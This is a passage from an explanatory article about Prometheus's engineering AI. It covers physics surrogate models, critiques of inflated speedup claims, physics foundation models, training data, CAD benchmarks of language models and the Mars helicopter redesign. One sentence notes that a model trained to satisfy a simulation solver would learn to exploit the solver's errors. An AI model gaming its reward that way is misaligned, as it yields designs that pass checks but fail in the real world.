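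A neural network may be worth paying for even if it doesn't lower the total bill, because it can save time. A company can run its 2,000 training simulations at the same time on many computers, and from then on its engineers get answers in seconds. The cost per customer also falls if many customers share one model. Prometheus creates most of its training data itself, Bajaj told Hoffman, so it has a strong reason to want models that work for more than one product.

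### Improving a shape with gradients

A surrogate can also show how to improve a design. Suppose a set of numbers p describes a bracket, such as its thicknesses, angles and hole positions, and the surrogate predicts the bracket's highest stress, J. The gradient ∂J/∂p tells the engineer how much the stress would change with a small change in each number. A program can then adjust them all together:

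new p = p − η × ∂J/∂p

where η sets the size of the step. The calculation that finds the gradient is the same kind that trains the network. During training it holds the example fixed and changes the weights, and here it holds the weights fixed and changes the shape. One gradient costs about as much as a few predictions, however many numbers describe the bracket.

The crude way to get a gradient is to change one number at a time and rerun the solver each time. With 50 numbers and 10 hours a run, that takes 51 runs, or 510 hours, before the first improvement. The adjoint method gets the whole gradient with roughly as much computation as one more simulation. But somebody has to build it into the solver, and *Surrogate Modeling of 3D Rayleigh-Benard Convection with Equivariant Autoencoders* (2025) describes that work as tedious and notes that most commercial codes do not provide gradients. A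 surrogate therefore has the largest advantage where the existing software has no adjoint.

Gradients also make the surrogate's mistakes more dangerous. The program moves the shape towards whatever the network predicts is best, and the network may be badly wrong about that shape. Engineers can limit the damage by running the solver on the improved shape every few steps and adding the result to the training examples, although this uses up some of the time the surrogate saves.

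### How much faster surrogates really are

Published speedups of a thousandfold or more are common, but many are misleading. McGreivy and Hakim collected 82 papers that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard solver on equations related to fluids. In 76 of the papers, the researchers claimed that machine learning was faster. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of those 76 (79%) had used an unfairly slow solver for the comparison.

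McGreivy and Hakim set two rules for a fair comparison. The network and the solver must be equally accurate or take equally long, and the solver must be an efficient one for the problem. Researchers often broke the first rule in a way that wasn't obvious. They generated training data with a slow, very precise solver, trained a less precise network on it, and compared the speeds of the two. McGreivy and Hakim point out that the same kind of comparison could show a solver to be far faster than itself, because a solver also runs faster and less precisely when it uses larger cells.

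They then repeated tests from ten of the papers with stronger solvers, and in seven cases the solver won. Some of the results changed drastically:

| Problem | Original claim for the network | Result against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid flow, with a Fourier neural operator | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Two-dimensional fluid flow, with a different method | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
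| A substance carried along a line | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| A simplified one-dimensional flow | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |

They also found that people rarely publish failures. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned a positive or negative result, 220 mentioned only positive ones. Their search ended in April 2023, and they left out solid mechanics and the averaged airflow calculations that carmakers use. The problems they chose to repeat were mostly simple ones in one or two dimensions, for which fast solvers exist. A network probably has a better chance of outperforming a simulation that takes hours.

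Later work has at least partly addressed this criticism. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) calls for benchmarks to identify separately the solver that a network is meant to replace, so that readers can tell whether the network did well because it is good or because the solver was weak. Hardware can also distort the comparison. In *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026), a network that predicts the flow of a gas was 26 times faster than the solver when both ran on the same ordinary processor, and 186 times faster when only the network was moved to a graphics processor. The paper gives both figures and notes that engineers would often run the solver on a graphics processor too.

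Huang and Stuart's study is the most useful follow-up because it measured accuracy properly while favoring the networks in other ways. It left out the resources needed for data and training and compared only the time for each new answer. In a problem about water seeping through rock, the network did more arithmetic than the solver for the same accuracy. It was still slightly faster on an ordinary processor and about ten times faster again on a graphics processor, though the solver used only one processor core. In a problem about swirling fluid, the network was about ten times faster than the solver on both kinds of hardware because one prediction replaced many small time steps.

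These advantages held only at low to moderate accuracy. For the water problem, the networks' errors stayed at about half a percent or more, while the solver could reach lower errors by using smaller cells. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 8,000 examples cut the network's error from 0.92% to 0.49%. At that rate, each halving of the error takes about ten times as many examples, so generating enough data soon becomes impractical.

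Huang and Stuart's car test comes closest to the work Prometheus has in mind. The network predicted only the pressure on the car's surface, with an average error of 12.0% to 13.5%, depending on the number of surface points. OpenFOAM, a solver widely used in industry, needed 31 minutes on 256 cores to reach 12.1%. With a coarser mesh and four cores, it took nine minutes and had an error of 26%. The percentages are not exactly comparable, because Huang and Stuart measured the solver against their own finer simulations and the network against simulations from an existing collection. Still, an engineer sorting through thousands of rough car shapes would probably use the network first and then run the solver on the best few.

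Bezos told CNBC about Prometheus's faster simulations but did not give their accuracy or name the solver, so nobody outside the company can apply McGreivy and Hakim's rules to that claim.

### Unfamiliar shapes and conditions

A solver applies the same equations to any shape, so an unusual shape is not in itself a problem. Its results can still be wrong, for instance if the cells are too large or the equations leave something out. A surrogate relies only on the patterns it learned from its examples. It can be very accurate for shapes that fall between those examples, but there is little reason to trust it for shapes outside their range.

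Average errors can hide poor predictions for individual designs. In Huang and Stuart's test, the network's worst prediction was for a relatively tall car with strong changes in pressure over the bonnet. That car came from the same collection of 8,000 designs as the training examples, and roof height was deliberately varied across the collection, so the network did poorly even on a familiar kind of design. A car with a type of air duct found nowhere in the collection would be a harder test.

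The network's output also included no warning of the failure. If a surrogate predicts the temperature throughout a part, an engineer can put the prediction back into the heat equation and see how badly it fits, which takes far less computation than solving the equation. Huang and Stuart's network was fast partly because it predicted only the pressure on the surface, which is not enough information for such a check.

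Networks that simulate change over time have a related problem. Small errors push the predicted state away from anything in the training data, and the network then has to base its next prediction on that state. Huang and Stuart reduced this problem by training the network on two or three steps in a row, but errors still built up over 30 steps. With a solver, an engineer can reduce the errors by using smaller cells and shorter time steps.

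Researchers can train several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning that a prediction may be wrong, or send doubtful cases to the solver. They can also have the solver start from the network's first guess and finish the calculation, which keeps the solver's accuracy but gives up some of the speed. Prometheus will probably need such methods, because its founders want to speed up invention, and inventors tend to ask about shapes that nobody has simulated.

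### One model for many kinds of physics

Training a neural network on a much wider range of examples might leave fewer cases unlike its training data. Researchers therefore train physics foundation models on many kinds of simulation at once, much as AI companies train language models on text about many subjects.

Wiesner and colleagues trained one such model, GPhyT, on seven sets of simulations of fluids and heat, totaling 1.8 terabytes. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its input is a few successive snapshots of, say, a flowing liquid, without the equations that apply. It estimates how fast each quantity is changing, then uses an ordinary numerical step to compute the next snapshot. Its typical error on single steps was about a seventh of that of the next-best model, DPOT, which Anandkumar had helped develop.

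Wiesner and colleagues also tested GPhyT on supersonic flow around an obstacle and on a turbulent layer of gas that loses heat by radiation, neither of which was in the training data. On these, GPhyT made smaller errors than the other models, but much larger ones than on familiar physics. It works only in two dimensions. Its developers say that no model of this kind can replace numerical solvers yet, and that practical engineering will require "orders of magnitude improvement" in accuracy and stability.

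In *PhysiX*, Nguyen, Koneru and Grover (2025) started from a model that Nvidia had trained on ordinary video, reasoning that it had already learned something about how things move. Their system compresses each simulation into a sequence of discrete symbols, and a network with 4.5 billion weights predicts the next symbols, as a language model predicts words. Compression loses fine detail, so they added a smaller network to restore it.

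PhysiX was tested on eight kinds of simulation, using an error scale on which predicting the average value everywhere would score about 1. For two fluid layers sliding past each other, its next-step error was 0.07, against 0.81 for the best of four specialised networks. For sound waves in a maze, however, its next-step error was 0.096, against 0.015 for the best specialised network. When the sound waves were predicted 27 to 56 steps ahead, PhysiX had an error of 2.2 and the baseline 1.3, so predicting the average would have been better than using either. PhysiX had the best average rank over the eight tasks, but it would not have been useful to an engineer working on acoustics.

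How much time a foundation model saves depends heavily on the solver it replaces. *Solver-as-Teacher* (2026), which presents a way to improve such models with a solver's help, reports timings for a network and several solvers on the same graphics processor. The network took 7 to 15 milliseconds per snapshot, whatever the physics, while the solvers took 0.2 to 44.5 milliseconds. The solver was 36 times faster in the simplest case, and the network was three times faster in the most computationally demanding one. Prometheus might see larger gains, since engineering simulations can take hours, but only if its networks stay accurate and do not have to grow as fast as the simulations do.

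Adapting a general model to a particular job can make it less general. In *Frozen in Time*, Mian, Cranmer and colleagues (2026) studied Walrus, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on 19 physical scenarios. They trained it further on simulated flow around a cylinder, a standard problem that was not in its original training data. After 20 passes through the new data, its error on one of the old scenarios had grown 35-fold, but only from about 0.1% to about 4%. The damage was more serious for sound waves in a maze, where the error rose from 4% to 40%. Magnetised fluids were hardly affected.

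Mian and colleagues then trained the model on laboratory measurements of a real flow around a cylinder, and its error on the simulated version rose eightfold. In this case, mixing in 1% of the old simulated data prevented more than 65% of that loss of accuracy. A company could also keep a separate copy of its model for each customer, but it would then have to maintain many specialised models instead of one general one.

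The hardest of these tests, by Oyen and colleagues at Los Alamos, used simulations of an explosive charge that deforms layers of copper, aluminium and polymer inside a steel case. The materials follow different laws, bend permanently and change phase, and some of the layers are very thin. Two foundation models, Poseidon and DPOT, did badly. In some predictions the thin layers disappeared, and Poseidon's predictions stopped changing after a few steps. A network that the researchers trained from scratch for this one problem gave the best results, though it also lost accuracy as the simulation went on.

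The comparison was uneven because Oyen and colleagues gave the adapted foundation models only 38 of the 3,850 training simulations, while the purpose-built network had all of them. Foundation models are supposed to need fewer examples, so this was a fair test of their main selling point, but they might have done better with more. The researchers also had to alter the models substantially to fit the larger and more detailed data, which made the earlier training less useful.

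### Is there such a thing as a general engineer?

These results bear on the objection from the unnamed early researcher at Prometheus who thinks that no single general engineer exists. 宇航猿 interprets the objection as being about the breadth of engineering. One system would have to work across mechanics, heat, electromagnetism and chemical engineering, which differ greatly, and 宇航猿 considers building it far harder than building a language model.

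The lack of human general engineers does not prove that a machine cannot be one, since no person has mastered every subject that a language model can discuss. Different branches of physics also share some mathematics. For example, the same equation describes how heat spreads and how a chemical spreads through a still liquid. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that training their model on several kinds of simulation together had helped it, as one would expect if some of what it learned from one kind carried over to others.

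But most foundation models so far have learned mainly from fluids, waves and similar problems, one simulation at a time, while a product combines effects that influence each other. At the Semafor conference, Bajaj gave the example of a small radio module in a phone, whose designers have to master its thermal, mechanical and electromagnetic behaviour together. The current heats the module, the heat makes its parts expand, and the new shape and temperature alter the electrical behaviour, which in turn changes the heating. A conventional multiphysics solver repeats these calculations until the results stop changing. If separate surrogates do the same, each one passes its errors to the next. For example, if three models each add a 5% overestimate and each output is proportional to the previous one, the result will be about 16% too high after a single round. A unified model could learn the combined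 behaviour directly, but its training examples would have to come from multiphysics simulations, which are among the most computationally demanding.

Manufacturing adds still more processes to simulate. Bezos told CNBC that there are hundreds of kinds of welding alone, besides stamping, forging, casting, 3D printing, milling and lithography. Many of these involve melting or permanent bending, which also helped make the Los Alamos simulations so difficult.

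Other companies disagree about whether one model should do all this. Anandkumar told Reuters that a single AI could handle any physics question a business might have, replacing the brittle, custom-made models used for each. P-1 AI, a startup that also wants to automate engineering, combines several specialised models, including surrogates for physics and models for geometry. *From Data Centers to Dyson Spheres*, an article by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argues that complex physical systems require this approach, and that AI agents should operate existing engineering software instead of replacing it.

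Prometheus seems to want both a general model and specialised ones. It is working on a unified multiphysics model, but Bajaj has called the artificial general engineer "really a set of tools". If he means that literally, the researcher's objection applies more to the name than to the company's goal, because a set of specialised tools could cover much of engineering without any one of them being general. The agents would then have to choose the right model for each question and detect when a design falls outside what any of the models can predict.

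## Training data, and whether a general language model could do the work

A surrogate or a multiphysics model needs examples to learn from, and examples of engineering work are hard to get. Language model developers could start with text from the internet, but Bezos and Bajaj acknowledged to Axios that no "Internet of manufacturing data" exists.

Shapes are the easier data to collect. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on industrial parts, drew on about 680,000 records from an online marketplace, mainly product images, and about 200,000 purchased records that included CAD files and drawings. Even so, the researchers usually had no manufacturer's CAD file to match a product photo.

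A CAD file shows what the finished part should look like, but usually not how hot the furnace was, how many attempts failed or why. Manufacturers keep such details private because competitors could use them. 宇航猿 writes that the process settings for aircraft engines, precision valves and analog chips have never been on the internet. Many traditional factories also lack even basic digital monitoring, so they would have little data to share even if they wanted to. Much of their knowledge is in their workers' heads.

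### What a foundry would have to record

Bezos gave the example of precision casting at the Semafor conference in November. A foundry pours molten metal into a mould and lets it solidify. A worker then checks an X-ray or CT scan for cracks and adds insulation to part of the mould, and the foundry tries again. According to 宇航猿, the worker decides where to put the insulation largely from experience.

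The insulation matters because metal shrinks as it solidifies. A thick section needs more liquid metal to make up for the shrinkage, and if the metal in the passage that feeds it freezes first, the section can develop a cavity or a crack. Insulating the passage keeps the metal in it liquid for longer.

An AI model could learn from this work if the foundry recorded, for every attempt:

- the shapes of the part and the mould, and the exact composition of the alloy
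- the temperatures of the metal and the mould, and how fast the metal went in
- the position, thickness and material of the insulation
- the temperature at several points as the part cooled
- the scan, with the position and size of each crack
- what the worker changed next

Failed attempts are as useful for training as successful ones. Suppose a part cracks with no insulation and with 3 mm of it, but comes out sound with 6 mm. From all three attempts, a model can learn that the minimum thickness for this shape is between 3 and 6 mm. If the foundry keeps only the final recipe, the model can learn that 6 mm works, but not whether 1 mm would have been enough.

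The foundry also has to record changes it did not intend. If a hotter batch of metal arrived on the day the worker added insulation, nobody can tell afterwards which of the two prevented the crack.

Experiments alone could not cover all the possibilities. With eight settings and three values for each, a foundry would need 3⁸, or 6,561, castings to try every combination for a single shape. Simulating the castings is much cheaper.

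### Where Prometheus gets its data

Bezos and Bajaj told Hoffman that they had gathered data from the established laws of physics and from the test results of manufacturers they declined to name. Bezos added that some of the data came from working with companies that were improving their processes. In November, Bajaj said that Prometheus produces synthetic data with its own multiphysics simulator. He said this makes the company much less dependent on manufacturers' sensitive data, and that it can train its basic models without their most secret processes.

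"The laws of physics" and "simulation" are largely the same source of training data, because the laws yield examples through simulation. To produce an example of something cooling, a solver needs the heat equation, the object's shape, the properties of its material and the conditions at its surface. Engineers can look up many of these values for a common steel at room temperature. They will probably find far fewer for a new alloy solidifying against a particular ceramic mould, and someone will have to measure the rest.

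The manufacturers' test results could show what a simulation can't, such as whether a real part cracked. Bezos's description of the partners is encouraging, because a company that is still improving a process probably has many recent failures to learn from. But the founders have not said how many partners there are, what they make or whether they share data on their failures. The founders also declined to tell Axios how they train the system.

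Prometheus could get more measurements by running its own experiments. Periodic Labs, which looks for new materials, combines AI with automated laboratories. A laboratory can record every attempt, including the failures, but it would have to be very large to cover engines, chips and bridges. Bezos told CNBC that creating the data sets is already expensive and is one reason the company has had to raise so much money.

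### When the simulator is wrong

A network that learns from a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes. Its error in the real world has two parts:

prediction − reality = (prediction − simulation) + (simulation − reality)

Training on more simulated examples can reduce the first part. It does nothing about the second.

A much simplified casting shows the problem, with invented numbers. Let D be how much hotter the metal is than the mould, and suppose that it falls by the same proportion every minute:

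D(t) = D₀ e^(−kt)

Here D₀ is the difference at the start, t is the time in minutes, and k describes how easily heat passes from the metal to the mould. If D₀ is 800 degrees and the simulator uses a k of 0.10, it predicts a difference of 294 degrees after ten minutes. A network trained on a million runs of this simulator will predict about 294 degrees too.

Now suppose a sensor in a real casting shows 360 degrees. This means that k should have been about 0.08. Engineers can correct the simulator and generate the training data again. With many measurements and several uncertain values, they look for the set of values θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

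Σ (measurementᵢ − simulationᵢ(θ))²

This is called calibration, and it works well if the simulator's equations are right and only its numbers are wrong. But the equations may also be wrong. With k at 0.08, the simulator predicts a difference of 162 degrees after twenty minutes. If the sensor shows 200, no single value of k fits both measurements. One possible cause is that the metal has shrunk away from the mould, leaving a gap that slows the flow of heat.

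The engineers could then add the gap to the simulator, or they could train a small network on measured castings to predict the missing 38 degrees and add its prediction to the simulator's result. The second method would not require knowing the cause of the difference, but they could trust the correction only for castings similar to those they had measured.

Calibration can also hide a mistake. A wrong value for k might cancel out a wrong value for the metal's heat capacity in one shape but not in another, so engineers should set aside some measurements, preferably from different shapes, to test the calibrated simulator.

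The hardest errors to correct are the ones nobody knows about. Nobody knew about the weaknesses in the GE9X's stators and seal until physical tests revealed them. A network trained on data from GE's earlier analysis would have learned that both parts were fine.

### How much of an advantage the data gives

On launch day in June, Bezos gave two rather different answers about the value of the company's data. When Faber asked whether it gave Prometheus a moat, meaning lasting protection against competitors, Bezos said it was "very differentiated" because nobody could build such a model without that kind of data. When Hoffman asked whether the data was proprietary, Bezos said the work was so difficult that "the last thing I'm worried about is moats".

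Both statements could be true. Prometheus may have data that others lack and still see the difficulty of the work as its better protection. But Bezos did not really tell either journalist whether a competitor could get the same data. Most of the data is synthetic, and a competitor with a good simulator and enough computers could probably make something similar, because the physics is public. The partners' test results would be harder to replace, especially if the partners have agreed to share them only with Prometheus.

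In November Bezos advised manufacturers that have truly unique data never to share it and to guard it against leaks. This is good advice for them, but Prometheus would benefit most from exactly that data. A manufacturer could train a private copy of Prometheus's model on its own records, which would give it a better tool but wouldn't help Prometheus's other customers. Another solution would be to own the manufacturers. Under a reported plan, an affiliated company would buy industrial firms, and according to Axios, those firms would feed data to Prometheus.

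### The founders' argument that text is not enough

Faber also asked Bezos why a large language model couldn't eventually do the same work. Bezos answered that he could read a thousand books on gymnastics and still be a bad gymnast. He repeated the comparison in November and added dancing.

In a newer example, he said that if six of the greatest physicists, including Newton, Einstein and Maxwell, were shut in a room and told to build a toaster oven, they would probably have no idea how. Maxwell's equations describe electricity and magnetism, but they are little help in making an oven, because theoretical physics and engineering work at different levels of detail.

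Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers need detailed knowledge of how particular shapes, materials and manufacturing processes behave.
2. Written descriptions contain too little of this knowledge (the gymnast).
3. Nobody can work it out from the general laws of physics alone (the toaster oven).
4. Large language models have learned mainly from text.
5. So a model that can do engineering has to learn from other kinds of data.

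The gymnastics example is the weaker of the two, because a gymnast has to train muscles and reflexes, while an engineer produces a design, which is information. The design can even be text, since engineers can write a CAD model as a computer program.

The toaster oven is a better example because the details matter. Somebody has to choose the heating wire, keep the outside cool enough to touch and find a door hinge that lasts. But language models are trained on far more than Maxwell's equations, including textbooks, patents, repair manuals and complaints from people whose ovens broke. The physicists would also do much better if they could leave the room, buy an oven, take it apart and test their own version.

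Bajaj gave another reason for a specialised company. He argued that specialisation has become unavoidable even among language models, and that Anthropic leads in coding because it concentrated on coding. His example supports focusing on one field more than it supports building a different kind of model, because the Claude models that Anthropic sells for coding are general language models.

### A language model that can run simulations

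The fourth step of the argument is the most open to challenge, because language models start with text but can now use software and get results back. A model asked for a bracket could write a program that builds it in CAD, send the shape to a solver and thicken any corner where the stress was too high, following the same loop as an engineer.

The model's developers could also use the results to train it. They would have it design thousands of brackets, score each one with the solver, and adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring designs become more likely. Bezos said that language models are very good at coding and mathematics. In both subjects, a computer can check many of the answers, which makes this kind of training practical. A solver can check engineering designs in a similar way, but more slowly.

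Researchers have begun to work on CAD agents that improve themselves with feedback from finite element analysis, a standard way of computing stress. *Test-Time Scaling for CAD Generation via Verifier-Free Consensus Selection* (2026) cites a paper on such agents from the same year.

If this works, a general language model would not need Prometheus's synthetic data, because it could produce its own by running solvers. Inaccurate simulators would still be a problem. A model rewarded for satisfying a solver will learn to exploit the solver's errors as readily as it learns good engineering, so its developers would also need measurements from real factories. Bezos is right that the training data has to come from somewhere other than the internet.

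### How well current models do CAD

Recent tests show how well general models can do the first part of the job, making the shape. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 55 cases taken from engineering practice. The model ran at its highest reasoning setting and could write and run code, search the web, and check and revise its own work.

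| Task | Result | Typical errors | Average time for complex cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the type of part | 12 of 12 correct | In an extra test without web search or a list of options, it took a hose-type coupling for a valve | 2.5 minutes |
| Find the machined features, such as holes and slots | 3 of 6 fully correct | Took the outside of a cylinder for a hole | 85 minutes |
| Build parts from engineering drawings | All solids valid in 6 of 8 cases | Parts that overlapped or did not fit together | 31 minutes |
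| Build parts from written descriptions | 12 of 12 met the listed requirements, 11 with valid solids | Gaps and missing mechanical connections | 98 minutes |
| Build parts from rendered images | Valid solids in 6 of 6 cases | Wrong scale and local details | 121 minutes |
| Turn a plain shape into an editable CAD model | 4 of 11 valid and correct after every edit | Dimensions that did not change together properly | 50 minutes |

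A solid is valid if its surface is closed and does not cross itself, which lets software tell the inside from the outside. A part can be valid in this sense without being useful.

The last task in the table is the most informative for engineers because they spend much of their time changing designs. In a good CAD model, widening a plate also moves the holes that belong near its edge. GPT-6 Astra produced a model with a construction history in all 11 cases, but Zou and colleagues found only six sound enough to test further. They made ten changes to each of the six, and 52 of the 60 changes worked. An engineer would welcome that success rate in a first draft, but would have to check every change.

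The results for written descriptions suggest that a language model can design objects. Six of the 12 descriptions specified what the part had to do and left the model to choose much of the design. But the model met all the listed requirements even when its design had gaps or lacked mechanical connections, because the requirements didn't cover those problems. A human engineer would usually assume that the pieces of a machine have to be connected.

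Fitting parts together was also a problem in other tasks. Of the three drawings with several parts, one produced parts that fitted together, one produced parts that overlapped, and one had missing structures and wrong dimensions. This supports Bajaj's point that words alone are not enough.

Zou and colleagues also tested whether the model improves its designs by checking them, which the case for language models depends on. It often did, but it left some serious errors in place and sometimes made other parts of the shape worse. The longest case took 3 hours and 41 minutes. An engineer may prefer to draw the parts themselves rather than wait that long for a draft in which two of them overlap.

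Li and colleagues ran a larger test on slightly older models. Each model received a description, a drawing, a photo or a rendered image of an industrial part, and wrote a program to build it in FreeCAD, a free CAD package. Li and colleagues compared the result with a reference shape using this score:

solid overlap = volume inside both shapes ÷ volume inside either shape

Identical shapes score 1, but a part can score almost as high despite some serious mistakes. If a bracket's mounting holes take up 2% of its volume and the model leaves them out, the bracket still scores 0.98, even though nobody could bolt it in place. A second score compares only the surfaces, so it penalizes errors in thin details more heavily. An AI judge also rated how well the part matched the original request on a scale of 0 to 100.

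| Model | Programs that produced a valid part | Solid overlap | Surface overlap | AI judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 0.38 | 0.14 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89% | 0.41 | 0.14 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 88% | 0.43 | 0.16 | 73 |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 0.45 | 0.17 | 72 |

The last three columns leave out failed programs, which makes Kimi K3's results look better. If a failure counted as zero, its solid overlap would fall to about 0.15 and GPT-5.5's to about 0.36. The parts from successful programs were often far from the reference, even after the scoring corrected for differences in position and overall size. The models often left out small features, made something that no longer looked like the requested product, or misplaced the pieces of an assembly.

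Li and colleagues then let GPT-5.5 work as an agent on 25 assemblies, so that it could run its program, read the errors and revise. As with GPT-6 Astra, this helped in some ways and not in others. More of its programs worked and the shapes matched better, but the judge's rating fell by seven points. The agent had no special CAD tools and might have done better with them.

GPT-6 Astra appears to have done better than these models, but the tests are too different to measure the progress. Zou and colleagues used far fewer cases and gave the model tools and hours to work. Neither test covered electronic circuits. Li and colleagues scored only the finished shape, so a bracket that would snap under its load could get full marks.

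Neither study included Prometheus's unreleased system, whose specialised models may be better at these tasks. A fair comparison would require giving the same design problems to that system and to a leading language model with access to a good solver, then building and testing the resulting designs.

A general model might also interpret the request, draw a first shape and call a specialised surrogate model to predict the heat or stress. Prometheus would then compete mainly on the accuracy of its surrogates, which depends on how many real measurements it can get from manufacturers.

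## What Prometheus's system has designed

In June, Bezos told CNBC it was "a little premature" to say much about what Prometheus had achieved. Five months later, at the Semafor conference, he said the system could produce whole designs for analog chips, radio equipment and valves within 12 hours, and that Blue Origin had tried the tools on two projects. An engineer at Prometheus has also had the system redesign NASA's Mars helicopter. The company has not published drawings, specifications or measurements for any of this work.

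### Twelve hours against six to nine months

宇航猿 reports that Bezos made the comparison with a team of 10 to 20 engineers working for six to nine months, which is 5 to 15 years of work for one person. Twelve hours is roughly 365 to 550 times shorter than six to nine months.

The 12 hours seem to be the time the system took, and may leave out the time people spent preparing the request and checking the result. The months are an estimate of how long a team would need, and nobody has reported that a real team designed the same chip to the same specification. Nobody has reported how much computing the system used either, and running on more machines can shorten the time a design takes.

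It is also not entirely clear what the system produced in the 12 hours. Tiarsmith and 宇航猿 both write about designs, but Faisal (2026), in *Jeff Bezos Is Back as a CEO*, writes that the system completes "simulations" in that time. That would be a smaller achievement, since engineers can only simulate a design they already have. Faisal's article came out two days after the other two and is probably worded more loosely.

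The likeliest reading is that the 12 hours end with a design file that the system has checked by simulation. For chips, they can't end with a tested part, because a foundry needs weeks or months to make one. A workshop could machine a simple valve in a day, but none of the three writers mentions a part that anybody built. Simulation can answer many questions about these products, though not all of them:

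| Product | What a simulation can predict | What engineers learn from a built part |
|---|---|---|
| Analog chip | Gain, noise and power use | How much real chips vary, and whether the simulation missed any interference between circuits |
| Radio | Signal strength and heating | Range in real surroundings, and interference with other equipment |
| Valve | Flow, pressure and stress | Leaks, sticking and wear after thousands of openings |

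The claim is most plausible for analog chips, which handle smoothly varying signals such as the voltage from a microphone. Their designers choose the dimensions of each transistor, and a change that reduces noise may use more power. Circuit simulators are accurate and often fast. If one simulation takes a second, a thousand processors can run about 43 million in 12 hours, far more than a team could try by hand. Researchers have been automating parts of this work for decades, so Prometheus could have built on existing methods.

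An analog chip can be anything from a voltage regulator with a few dozen transistors to a converter with many thousands. The size of Bezos's hypothetical team suggests a fairly complicated chip, but without a specification, other engineers can't tell how difficult it was to design.

Designing quickly also helps much less if the design fails when somebody builds it. If making and measuring a chip takes three months, a team that spends seven and a half months on the design and gets it right the first time finishes after ten and a half months. A system that takes half a day for each design but needs three attempts finishes after about nine months, only six weeks sooner.

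### Blue Origin's trials and the wait for a product

宇航猿 reports that Blue Origin has privately tested the tools on two projects, but doesn't name them or give any results. "Tested" could mean anything from a few engineers briefly trying the software to an engine now containing a part it designed. Rockets contain many valves and carry radios, so some of the twelve-hour designs might have come from these trials, but none of the reports makes that connection.

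Bezos owns Blue Origin, so its willingness to try the tools is weak evidence that other companies would pay for them. It could still be a very useful tester, because it builds rocket engines and has stands to run them on. Its engineers could test a part that Prometheus's system designed under real heat and pressure, then compare the measurements with the predictions. Other manufacturers would learn more from one published comparison of that kind than from another report of how quickly the system designed something.

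Other manufacturers can't try the tools yet, because Prometheus still hasn't set a release date. It had not announced any customers when Faisal wrote about it in late November. In the June interview with CNBC, Bajaj agreed that the company still had to create an interface for engineers. This may be a bigger job than it sounds, because the tools can work well for the people who built them and still confuse other engineers.

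Bezos seems to want many customers eventually. He said in November that manufacturing was too large a market for a closed system and that Prometheus would have to work with thousands of outside companies. So far, Blue Origin is the only user he has named.

### One prompt for a Mars helicopter

The Mars helicopter is the only design whose steps Prometheus has described in any detail. The real one, Ingenuity, arrived on Mars with the Perseverance rover in 2021 and made the first powered flight on another planet. It had two rotors stacked on the same axis, turning in opposite directions. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California led its development.

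One of Prometheus's engineers had worked on that project at JPL. According to 宇航猿, the engineer asked the system in a single prompt to redesign the helicopter. The system compared a quadrotor (four rotors, like most small drones), a helicopter with two counter-rotating rotors on one axis, and a fixed-wing aeroplane. It asked questions where the engineer's intention was unclear, and chose the two coaxial rotors, an arrangement very similar to Ingenuity's.

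It also calculated dimensions to suit the thin Martian air, including the chord of the blades (their width from front edge to back edge). Finally, it produced a set of requirements for the aircraft. 宇航猿 does not give the dimensions, the requirements or the time the work took.

The questions and requirements may be the most promising part. A tool that asks about details missing from a request could avoid mistakes like the unconnected pieces in some of GPT-6 Astra's designs.

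### Why hovering on Mars is hard

A hovering rotor holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. Let ρ be the density of the air, A the area of the circle the blades sweep, and v the speed of the air as it passes through that circle. The mass of air passing through each second is ρAv. In the ideal case, the air keeps speeding up below the rotor until it reaches 2v. The thrust T equals the mass of air per second times its final speed:

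T = ρAv × 2v = 2ρAv²

Solving this for v, and multiplying thrust by speed to get the power P, gives:

v = √(T / (2ρA))

P = Tv

Ingenuity had a mass of 1.8 kg and flew in air roughly 100 times thinner than Earth's, according to Space Daily's *NASA's 1.8-kilogram Ingenuity helicopter flew through Martian air roughly 100 times thinner* (2026). NASA gives its rotor diameter as 1.2 metres, so A is about 1.13 square metres. The two rotors share nearly the same column of air, so the area counts only once. Gravity on Mars is 3.71 m/s², which makes the helicopter's weight, and the thrust it needs, 6.7 newtons. Taking the air density as 1.2 kg per cubic metre on Earth and 0.012 on Mars, the results are:

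| Case | Thrust | Air speed through the rotor | Ideal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martian air | 6.7 N | 15.7 m/s | 105 W |
| Earth's air, same thrust | 6.7 N | 1.6 m/s | 10.5 W |
| Earth's air, with the helicopter's weight on Earth | 17.7 N | 2.6 m/s | 45 W |

For the same thrust, air 100 times thinner requires ten times the power. Mars's weaker gravity makes up for some of this, so the same aircraft needs a little over twice as much power to hover there as on Earth. The real figure is much higher than the ideal one because blades have drag and motors waste energy. NASA put Ingenuity's average power in flight at about 350 watts.

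A bigger rotor or battery wouldn't easily solve this problem. To bring the ideal power back down to 10.5 watts, the rotor would need 100 times the area, making it 12 metres across and far heavier than the rest of the aircraft. A bigger battery also adds weight, and each 10% of extra weight raises the ideal power by about 15%.

The same physics shows the trade-offs the system faced in choosing a configuration. Four rotors 0.6 metres across fit in a square with 1.2-metre sides and together sweep the same area as one 1.2-metre rotor. The ideal power is therefore the same for a quadrotor of that size, and the choice depends on other things, such as the weight of the arms and the poorer performance of small blades in thin air. Two full-size rotors side by side would need only 74 watts, but the aircraft would be twice as wide, and Ingenuity had to travel folded up under a rover. Putting both rotors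 on one axis saves that space. Since they turn in opposite directions, their twisting forces on the body cancel and the helicopter needs no tail rotor.

An aeroplane's lift is ½ρV²SC, where ρ is the density of the air, V the aeroplane's speed, S its wing area and C the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and angle. With half a square metre of wing and a C of 0.8, an aeroplane as heavy as Ingenuity would have to fly at about 190 km/h to stay up on Mars. It could cover a lot of ground but would need somewhere flat to land.

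A rotor blade is a wing that moves in a circle, so a similar formula gives an estimate of its chord, c. For four identical rectangular blades of length R, turning at Ω radians per second, adding up the lift along each blade gives:

c = 1.5T / (ρCΩ²R³)

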